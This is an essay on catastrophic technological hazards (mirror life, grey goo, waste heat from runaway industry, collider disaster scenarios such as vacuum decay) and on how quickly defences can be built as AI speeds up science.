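In 2026 the United States went further and barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The policy doesn't control privately funded work. Doing so would take an act of Congress, and by September no government had passed a law against mirror-life research. Scientists were divided over the ban, and some also feared that the policy's vague wording would discourage useful research on infectious disease.

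*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) recommends starting work on laws and treaties now because they take so long. It treats countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

It is uncertain how long governments have before someone can create mirror life. The 2024 warning put the capability at least a decade away, and two of the scientists behind that warning write in Think Global Health that the capability could arrive within 10 to 30 years. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) give the same range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard.

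Adamala told Scientific American that the remaining steps don't depend on breakthroughs that might never happen. If she is right, abundant AI labour could shorten the wait considerably. A tenfold acceleration would cut 10 to 30 years to one to three, though the laboratory work would probably not speed up that much. An aligned superintelligence could decline to help, but general advances in building cells would still make the task easier for anyone who tried.

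### "Grey goo"

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a mechanical version of this danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected engineers to learn to build machines molecule by molecule, including machines that could copy themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as "grey goo".

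In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) tested the "matter of days" claim against physics. He begins with the smallest plausible machine, which would weigh about as much as the simplest cell and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. If copying time were the only limit, one such machine and its descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours. They could use at most about 23 per cent of the biosphere's mass, because he assumes they are made largely of carbon.

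Most of the limits are weaker than they look. Machines drifting on the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. The designs of the time needed a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things. Waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, but a different design might need less sulphur.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules, several times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. If the machines worked too quickly, they would burn the biomass they were consuming or boil the water in it. They would need about 20 months to convert the world's biomass while keeping global warming to about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. Much slower machines might never finish, because plants can replace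 between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months seems too long. It implies about 5 × 10^23 joules of heat, but Freitas also calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules. The machines could also use sunlight, but that sunlight would warm the Earth anyway. If they released only 10^23 joules, they could consume the biosphere in about four months without exceeding 4°C of warming.

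Four months might be enough if a defence were ready to use, but that period would come late in the machines' growth. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would cause 4°C of warming only once they weighed about ten million tonnes in total. Satellites might detect hot spots earlier, so Freitas recommends constant infrared surveillance.

He concludes that vigilant monitoring would catch every version of the scenario early, but one of his own examples leaves very little time. In "grey dust", airborne machines feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight until they block out the sun. They multiply so fast that only three and a half hours pass between the first 1 per cent of dimming and complete darkness. Sensors that could detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount would extend the warning to about 14 hours. (This calculation ignores the time the dust would need to spread, which could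 add weeks if it began in one place.)

Freitas imagines cleaning the air with other tiny machines that cannot copy themselves and that sweep the atmosphere with nets. Defenders would launch 88 kilograms of them from each of a million sites, so they would have to build and distribute the machines in advance. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) maintains that such defences should be feasible but would take significant effort. The book also mentions the computer scientist Bill Joy's objection that such a shield would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

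Accidental grey goo seems less likely now than it did in 1986. Freitas thought that a machine able to live on the whole biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to design. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argues that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A small factory could build products, including parts for more factories, while staying in one place and depending on people for materials and instructions. Like a printer, such a factory could not run wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explains that systems without self-replication are also simpler and more efficient, and complains that the fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between states.

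This is a strong reason to think an accident is unlikely, because engineers would have to add abilities that their products don't need. It is a weaker reason to think nobody will cause a catastrophe on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, but thought it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to. Superintelligence could remove much of the difficulty. Safety would then depend on who could instruct the factories and whether the factories blocked some designs.

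All of this assumes that molecular manufacturing is possible. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that tiny mechanical fingers would be too fat and sticky to put atoms where engineers wanted them. Drexler replied that his proposals didn't need such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

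Cells are proof that molecular machines can copy themselves in water from a limited set of materials, but not that a diamond-like machine could live on anything it touched. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still described general-purpose molecular manufacturing as a goal that might be possible in principle. It suggested synthetic biology as one route, in which engineers would first learn to modify the machinery of cells and then move further from natural designs. A superintelligence could probably find out whether the idea works much sooner than people could, since it could do much of the design work by simulation.

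### Factories that build factories

The industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would also be a kind of replication. No single machine could copy itself, but mines, power stations, factories and robots would together produce more of themselves, with little need for human workers.

In the earlier example, where factories take two years to copy themselves, industry doubles about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly robots could pay for their own replacements. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and can work five times as many hours as a person who earns $50,000 a year. It does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs perhaps $25,000 to run, so it earns back its price in less than six months. If owners spent all of these net earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double about twice a year.

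That calculation assumes that a robot's work stays as valuable when there are billions of robots, which it probably wouldn't. But robots would also become cheaper to make, and investors could add money from outside. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as a sign of what physics allows. They don't predict that industry will grow that fast, and they note that industry, unlike fruit flies, needs planning permission.

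Growth like this would eventually heat the planet, because almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Today that heat is only about 0.01 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that Earth would be about 25°C warmer if nuclear fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on it. Their figure fits a power output equal to half the sunlight that Earth absorbs, for which their formula gives about 27°C. An output equal to half of all the sunlight that falls on Earth, including what clouds and ice reflect, would give about 37°C. Either increase would be far worse than any forecast of warming from greenhouse gases.

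Energy use would have to grow to about 3,000 times today's level, or double nearly 12 times, to equal half the sunlight Earth absorbs. A hundred times today's use would already be harmful. If it came from fusion, it would add about as much heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which climate scientists expect to warm the world by around 3°C. The table shows how soon this could happen if energy use grew in step with industry.

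| Doubling time | 100 times today's energy use | Half of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 230 years | 400 years |
| 2.5 years | 17 years | 29 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 6 years |

As with the escaped gram, most of the change comes at the end. By the same formula, warming would rise from about 4°C to 27°C in the last three doublings, which would take a year and a half at six months each. The oceans would delay some of this warming.

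This hazard is an example of Bostrom's Type 2b vulnerability, in which many people each do something slightly damaging because they benefit from it. The owner of each new power station would get all of its profit and suffer only a tiny share of the warming, so the hazard could arise without a weapon, attacker or accident.

Waste heat would be much easier to prevent than mirror bacteria or grey goo, because it depends on well-understood physics and nobody would have to find every power station. Solar panels on the ground would add far less heat than fusion, since the Earth would absorb most of that sunlight anyway. Industry could also move into space, where self-replicating spacecraft might continue the expansion. A protector could calculate the limit long before anyone reached it, but would still need governments to agree on a cap and enforce it, while any country that ignored the cap could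 double its industry every few months.

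## Physics experiments that could destroy a planet or more

A physics experiment might do all its damage the first time somebody ran it, whereas waste heat would build up over years and anyone could calculate its danger in advance. If the experiment started a self-sustaining reaction in ordinary matter or empty space, it could destroy the Earth without anyone intending harm, which would make it a Type 0 vulnerability.

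Physicists have studied the risk of planetary destruction most closely for particle colliders, which smash together beams of particles moving at almost the speed of light. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to collide gold nuclei. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Frank Wilczek called one disaster scenario "not plausible", and his comments prompted a surge of questions from journalists. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three colleagues to examine the fears. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), covers three scenarios, and later reviews of the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, covered all three again.

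### Strangelets, black holes and a new vacuum

Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. Nobody has ever observed any, but in 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, might then turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter and go on growing until it had converted the whole Earth. Jaffe and colleagues list four things that would have to be true:

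1. Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star.
2. Lumps about the size of a nucleus last long enough to meet other matter.
3. The stable form of a strangelet has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei.
4. A collider can produce such lumps.

For a collider to make a dangerous strangelet, small lumps of strange matter would have to be stable, carry a negative charge and form in the collisions. Physicists consider each of these unlikely. Surface effects should make small lumps fall apart. Strange quarks are heavy, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them than of the other two kinds, which would give it a positive charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in the wall of the collider. Collisions are also a poor way to make something so fragile. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and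 colleagues, 2008) compares the chance of making a strangelet to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. A strangelet would break up at tens of billions of degrees, while collisions at RHIC exceed a trillion.

A collider could make a black hole only if gravity were far stronger at short distances than Einstein's theory implies. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that, even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times too weak. Some later theories add extra dimensions of space, in which gravity could become strong enough for the LHC to make tiny black holes. Such a black hole would be dangerous only if it lasted, stayed inside the Earth, and swallowed matter fast enough to do serious harm before the Sun dies. Physicists expect it to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, though nobody has yet observed this radiation directly.

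The last scenario concerns the vacuum, which is the lowest-energy known state of the fields that fill space. If a lower state exists, our vacuum is only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A large enough bubble of the lower state would expand at almost the speed of light and change the laws of physics inside it. Nobody in its path would have useful warning, and life as we know it could not survive inside.

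Under the Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, our vacuum may well be metastable, depending largely on the mass of the top quark. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable only if that mass is below about 171.5 ± 0.4 GeV (billion electronvolts). *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. The measurements therefore slightly favour metastability, but undiscovered particles could change the result. Even if the vacuum is metastable, its expected lifetime is far longer than the present age of the universe, so the danger would come from somebody setting off the decay early.

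### What cosmic rays have already tested

The main reason for confidence that colliders are safe is that similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years. Cosmic rays, mostly protons and other nuclei from space, strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars at high energies. Most of a cosmic ray's energy goes into pushing the debris forward, so it needs about 100,000 TeV (trillion electronvolts) to match the 14 TeV of a head-on collision at the LHC. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that much energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times. The equivalent figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10^31 for all the stars in the visible universe.

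This argument works best for vacuum decay. A bubble would grow whether or not the collision that made it was moving, and it would eventually reach us from almost anywhere we can see. In 1983, the astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees first estimated how many high-energy collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. The updated estimate is about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies. RHIC's designers planned about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay was below about 2 × 10^−36.

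A strangelet or black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving fast, while one made in a head-on collision could be almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up before it could do any harm, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth.

Jaffe and colleagues tried to allow for this by studying the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere. Cosmic-ray iron has struck lunar iron about 10^28 times, at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has survived. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rujula and Heinz looked instead at collisions between cosmic rays in space, some of which leave slow products. Gas clouds would sweep up any lasting strangelets and later form stars, and dangerous strangelets would make those stars explode. The modest number of supernovae that astronomers see therefore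 limits how often collisions can produce such strangelets.

Playing devil's advocate, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) points out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the lunar argument depends on treating iron as equivalent to gold. With that assumption, Jaffe and colleagues had put the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime below 1 in 100,000 using collisions at RHIC's energies, and below 2 in 100 billion using collisions at lower energies. But very heavy nuclei are rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon, so if only collisions between two of them make strangelets, the Moon's survival puts no useful limit on the risk.

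Kent found gaps in the supernova argument too. For example, a strangelet that lasted for a second could destroy the Earth if a collider made it, but would decay in space long before it became part of a star. He also questioned whether a positively charged strangelet is always harmless. In the Sun, pressure could overcome the electric repulsion that keeps it away from other nuclei. A strangelet made in a collider would be very unlikely to reach the Sun by itself, but people send spacecraft towards the Sun, and one built with parts reused from a collider might carry it there.

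None of this makes a strangelet more likely to exist. Kent says his objections do not affect the theoretical arguments, and Jaffe and colleagues reply that they never regarded the cosmic-ray limits as central to their case. That is a reasonable defence of RHIC, but it means that the safety case rested on physicists' understanding of matter nobody had ever seen, rather than on its most impressive numbers.

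That case grew stronger when RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the simple model that describes gold collisions also described these. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the LHC is less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its collisions are at least as hot and contain a lower concentration of the particles a strangelet would need. But relying only on the supernova argument, and assuming that strangelets appear only at the highest energies, makes the LHC look about 50,000 times less well protected than RHIC. The two comparisons disagree because the second deliberately leaves out what physicists have learned from collision experiments.

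The LHC review gives several arguments that any black holes the collider made would not endanger the Earth. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably don't lose their electric charge either, because physicists explain both effects in much the same way. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth and the Sun, but not through white dwarfs or neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars. In the theories where a black hole could consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime, it would consume these stars much faster. Astronomers see many white dwarfs and neutron stars that are far too old for this to be happening.

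### Whether survival is evidence of safety

However often planets are destroyed, every observer will find that their own planet has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long history therefore gives a false sense of security. Vacuum decay might destroy a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and we might have been very lucky.

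One remedy is to look at places whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets in the solar system has become a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and some stars are over ten billion years old. This mostly solves the problem for strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay. A vacuum decay bubble would expand at almost the speed of light, so we would see it destroy another star only as it reached us.

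So Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike each region at random, once every τ years on average, then

chance that a region survives for t years = e^(−t/τ)

If τ, the average time before such a disaster destroys a given region, were one billion years, a region intact five billion years after the Big Bang would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting until the Earth formed. Most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours, and the Earth's late formation would be a strange coincidence. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters happen less than once per billion years. Using the RHIC review's figure that natural events are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to set off a disaster, they put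 the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) identifies an error in this argument. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If such disasters happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first four billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer how common these disasters are from the Earth's formation date. Kent also objects that, under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000.

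The objection seems right for most of the disasters on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, but it is much weaker against vacuum decay, which destroys a whole region and so prevents later planets from forming there. Vacuum decay is also the disaster for which the formation date was most needed, since the other planets and the old stars already provide evidence about the rest. The limit of one natural disaster per billion years is therefore still reasonably well supported, but the one-in-a-trillion figure for accelerators is less so.

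### Experiments that nature has not run

Tegmark and Bostrom say their result holds only if events equivalent to the experiment happen more often in nature. More powerful colliders meet this condition less easily. Physicists have proposed a 100 TeV collider, which would have about seven times the energy of the LHC. A cosmic ray needs about 50 times as much energy to match this collider as to match the LHC, and cosmic rays that energetic are thousands of times rarer.

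Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the black-hole analysis for a 100 TeV collider. They assumed, contrary to almost all theory, that black holes never evaporate. The existence of old white dwarfs still rules out dangerous charged black holes. It does not rule out neutral ones in some theories with two extra dimensions, because the heavier black holes that cosmic rays would make might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Even in those cases, a black hole would take at least hundreds of thousands of years to consume the Earth. The result gives little reason to fear a 100 TeV collider, but it shows that the astronomical evidence starts to become inconclusive not far beyond present technology.

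For vacuum decay, the evidence extends to much higher energies. The most energetic cosmic rays collide head-on at more than 10^8 TeV, about seven million times the energy of the LHC, and have done so often enough that Jaffe and colleagues consider collisions at these energies safe. No known natural process collides particles at the Planck energy, about 10^16 TeV, where physicists need a quantum theory of gravity that they don't yet have. With existing technology, a machine that did so would be 10,000 light-years long, according to Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, which proposes a treaty between civilizations to forbid such experiments.

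High energy may not be enough to set off vacuum decay, however. According to the online essay *Destroying the universe*, if the Standard Model is right, the smallest dangerous bubble would contain less than a kilojoule, roughly the energy in a pinch of sugar. But to form it, a great many particles would have to come together in one exact and extremely orderly pattern, and ordinary collisions, however violent, produce hot disorder instead. The essay's author knows of no realistic way to create the pattern, even with very advanced technology, and puts the chance that a galaxy-wide civilization could trigger vacuum decay by any route at about 25 per cent.

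Cosmic rays are little help in judging that chance, because their collisions almost never involve more than two particles, and never a careful arrangement of many. This is a version of Nielsen's objection to the argument from chance, which is that random events have explored very few of the arrangements that a deliberate search could find. A much more advanced physics would probably differ from ours more in how precisely it could control matter than in the energy it used, and nature provides the least evidence about the effects of such precise control.

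Physicists who work on the subject disagree sharply. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, wrote to 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that the vacuum is metastable. The survey then asked them to assume that it is, and to estimate the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, while five gave answers between 90 and 100 per cent. (The paper reports a mean of 18.8 per cent, but the individual answers it describes imply at least 25.)

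Several respondents who answered zero argued that if decay could be triggered, the heat after the Big Bang or some later natural event would already have triggered it. Those at the other extreme thought that a determined civilization could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Neither argument is conclusive. The early universe was hot but disorderly, so it may never have produced the pattern needed to trigger decay. And the laws of physics allow many things that nobody could bring about, such as a black hole heavier than all the matter within reach. Stone and colleagues also suspect that some respondents gave low figures because they feared that newspapers would use the results to attack existing colliders, although the survey has no bearing on the safety of those colliders.

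### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation that an experiment is safe gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the other possibility:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. (All three numbers are invented.) Then

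P(disaster) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower figure in the report would hardly change it. The legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the LHC review, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The total would still be about one in ten million if that figure replaced one in a billion and the other two numbers stayed the same.

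A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Physics may be more reliable, but its safety arguments can be long. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps to conclude that the risk is below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

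The history of RHIC supports them. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety report had ignored observer selection effects. Ord and colleagues treat this as a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found and fixed. If Kent is right, the fix also contained a mistake.

A safety argument can fail because of an arithmetical mistake, a model that leaves out something important, as the Castle Bravo designers' model did, or an error in the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it from within. A superintelligence could check every calculation many times and try thousands of alternative models. Ruling out a mistake like Kelvin's would be much harder, since correcting a theory often takes new experiments,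 and the dangerous experiment may be the one that would reveal the error.

The least certain number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the second half of the formula had to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

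Most mistakes in a proof that the LHC is safe would leave its conclusion true. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, extra dimensions would still have to exist in a suitable form and evaporation would have to fail, among other conditions. An estimate well below 0.15 per cent therefore seems defensible for the LHC. Physicists couldn't list comparable unlikely conditions for an experiment at the Planck energy, because they don't know what theory applies there.

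Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil is safe, but nobody has a plausible account of how it could end the world either. Not dropping it therefore seems just as likely to end the world, and the two fears cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe a mechanism, however improbable, by which it could cause such a disaster.

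Adding an independent safety argument can greatly reduce the risk from a flawed one. If a second argument for the invented experiment also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only one time in a million. The total risk would fall from one in ten million to about 1.1 in a billion, close to the original figure. This works only if the two arguments don't share a mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team argue for safety while another looks for ways it could fail. Using copies of a single AI for both teams might work poorly, because they would probably overlook the same things.

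### A vulnerable universe

People often propose settling other planets as insurance against disasters on Earth. That would help against a black hole that swallowed one planet, but it would not protect against vacuum decay. It might even make vacuum decay more likely, as Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). A civilization spread across the galaxy would occupy a vast number of star systems, and the inhabitants of each would have great resources and their own ideas. If the inhabitants of any one system could destroy all the others, sooner or later some probably would, on purpose or by accident.

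Even a tiny risk of triggering vacuum decay adds up across many settled systems. If each of 100 billion systems has a one in a trillion chance per century of triggering it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. Toby Ord, quoted by Stone, says that a civilization of this size would face "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century".

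Stone's sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), names other candidates, including faster-than-light travel and ideas so harmful and contagious that they could bring down a civilization. The most concrete is an armed spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material around each star and attacks any inhabited system it finds. After 37 doublings, one craft would have more descendants than there are systems in the galaxy Stone considers. Unlike a bubble of new vacuum, these spacecraft can be shot down. Stone thinks they may be easy to defend against, perhaps with fields of debris around each system, unless somebody releases them in empty regions where they can multiply undisturbed.

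The risk depends heavily on how much energy these disasters require. If triggering vacuum decay took the resources of a million stars, 100 billion systems could form at most 100,000 groups able to try it. At the same one in a trillion chance for each group, the risk would fall to one in ten million per century. Stone suggests limiting how many stars anyone may own and giving an enforcer the power to stop those who exceed the limit, but he worries that the enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, enforcement would also have to be present in every system from the beginning, so Stone wants a system of government in place before the first settlers leave.

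The inhabitants may also come to agree with one another, which Stone considers one of the strongest reasons not to worry. Advanced civilizations wouldn't need to share all their values, as long as practically none of them wanted to run an experiment that might destroy everything. But even a well-meaning civilization could trust a flawed safety argument, and with 100 billion civilizations doing their own physics, even rare flaws would occur many times.

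It is also quite possible that no such disaster can happen. Stone's estimate of the probability that at least some of these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies between 20 and 70 per cent "depending on the day". If the chance per system is zero, the total risk across 100 billion systems is also zero. Even if vacuum decay is possible, it would not necessarily destroy everything, because the universe is expanding and a bubble could never reach galaxies that were far enough away when it formed. *Destroying the universe* includes a simple model in which some settled galaxies survive for this reason, mostly those at the edge of the settled region.

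Stone also considers sending the same AI to govern every system. The systems' risks would then no longer be independent, because the AI would make much the same decisions everywhere about which experiments to run. Disaster would be very unlikely if those decisions were right and almost certain if they were wrong, so it would be vital to get the judgements behind them right before the first ship left.

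## The race between a hazard and its defence

Nothing could stop a bubble of new vacuum once it had formed. Most other hazards allow some kind of defence, and the danger depends on whether people can put it in place soon enough. The warning time runs from the moment someone can foresee a hazard to the moment someone can cause it. The defence time is how long it takes to design a defence, build it and put it in place. If defenders start work as soon as they foresee the hazard, then

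window of exposure = defence time − warning time

whenever the defence time is longer. During that window somebody could cause the catastrophe, and no adequate defence would be ready.

Suppose scientists can foresee a new weapon 20 years before anyone can make it. Designing a defence takes 12 years, and building and installing it takes three. (All these numbers are invented.) The defence is ready after 15 years, with five to spare, so there is no window. Now suppose AI speeds up discovery and design k-fold, while construction takes as long as before:

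window = 12/k + 3 − 20/k = 3 − 8/k

The weapon arrives before the defence once k exceeds about 2.7. At k = 10, the weapon arrives after two years and the defence after 4.2, leaving the world exposed for 2.2 years. The gap never exceeds three years, however large k becomes, because building the defence is the only slow step left.

The 8 in the formula is the warning time minus the design time, in years. If the warning time is shorter than the design time, faster science reduces the exposure. With five years of warning instead of 20, the world would be exposed for ten years at the old pace but 3.7 years at k = 10. Faster science therefore creates a period of exposure to hazards that used to give enough warning, and shortens the period for hazards that used to give too little. In both cases, the period ends up close to the time it takes to build the defence.

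COVID-19 shows how little design time can matter. In January 2020, researchers settled on the design of one of the main vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, helped by years of earlier work on related viruses. American regulators first authorized a COVID vaccine that December, and half the world's population had received a full course about a year later. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key meeting of the US drug regulator took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

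### Closing the window

Construction doesn't have to speed up as much as science. In the example with 20 years' warning, at k = 10, the window closes if building takes less than about ten months, which is 3.75 times as fast as before. Automated factories might make equipment that quickly, but they would do less for a defence that depends on inspections, training or people's consent.

Defenders can also do some of the building before they know what the hazard is. If two of the three years were needed for factories, storage and delivery networks that would suit many defences, having these in place beforehand would shrink the window at k = 10 to about ten weeks.

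A general-purpose defence goes further, because people can install all of it in advance. If it works against the new hazard, there is no window in which they are unprotected. Nielsen gives fire safety as an example. Societies use fire-resistant materials, install alarms and enforce building codes rather than trying to make matches safe. These measures protect against fires from almost any cause, including causes that nobody thought of when the building went up. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on them.

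### Whether faster science favours defenders

The window formula assumes that new technology reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) assumes instead that large organizations get it first, and concludes that faster science makes the world safer.

New technologies usually start out expensive. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand American workers, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. People who want to kill on a huge scale also have trouble recruiting, because few people share their aim. Defenders can recruit openly. In 2020, for example, roughly one in every 20 to 25 scientific papers was about COVID-19.

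In Clancy's model, the number of capabilities available to large organizations, A, grows at a rate g each year. Small groups get the same capabilities T years later, so the number available to them, a, is A ÷ (1 + g)^T. A share s of all capabilities is protective and a share o is offensive. Large organizations only defend and small groups only attack. Then

safe-to-offensive ratio = sA ÷ (oa) = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

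Faster growth raises this ratio because attackers always use technology that is T years old, and more progress now happens in those T years. This is true even if science produces many more offensive capabilities than protective ones.

AI could weaken this advantage by helping small groups catch up. Suppose it gives them a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organizations would otherwise have. Small groups then have a + x(A − a), and the ratio becomes

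s ÷ (o × [(1 − x)(1 + g)^(−T) + x])

As growth speeds up, the first term in the square brackets shrinks towards zero but x remains, so the ratio cannot exceed s ÷ (ox). In the table, s and o are equal. One year of growth at 22 per cent equals about ten years at 2 per cent.

| Share of the gap that AI closes (x) | 2% growth, T = 20 years | 22% growth, T = 20 years | 22% growth, T = 2 years | Highest possible ratio |
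|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 52 | 1.5 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

If AI closes none of the gap, a tenfold acceleration helps defenders greatly. If it closes half the gap, the ratio doesn't double, and if it closes nine-tenths, the acceleration makes almost no difference.

The fourth column shows a second weakness. Clancy holds T fixed while growth speeds up, but T is mostly the time engineers need to make a technology cheap and simple, and AI would presumably speed up that work too. If T shrinks in proportion to the speed-up in growth, the gain disappears for any value of x. T would probably shrink less than that, since small groups would still need equipment and practice, so some of the gain should remain.

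The model also counts capabilities but does not account for whether the defences work against the hazards, and fifty-two protective technologies are no use if none of them stops a particular weapon. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave, where even a very good system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker system. If a field approaches a ceiling beyond which better AI adds little, defenders may also have hardly any lead left.

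Clancy offers separate evidence that the danger might eventually fall. It comes from a forecasting tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a good record in shorter-term forecasts. The specialists' median answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity will rise from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13 per cent in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' answers imply a much lower risk that barely falls after its peak, from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent. These figures exclude the futures that matter most here, those in which AI transforms the world, and nobody knows how much of the decline the forecasters attributed to better defences.

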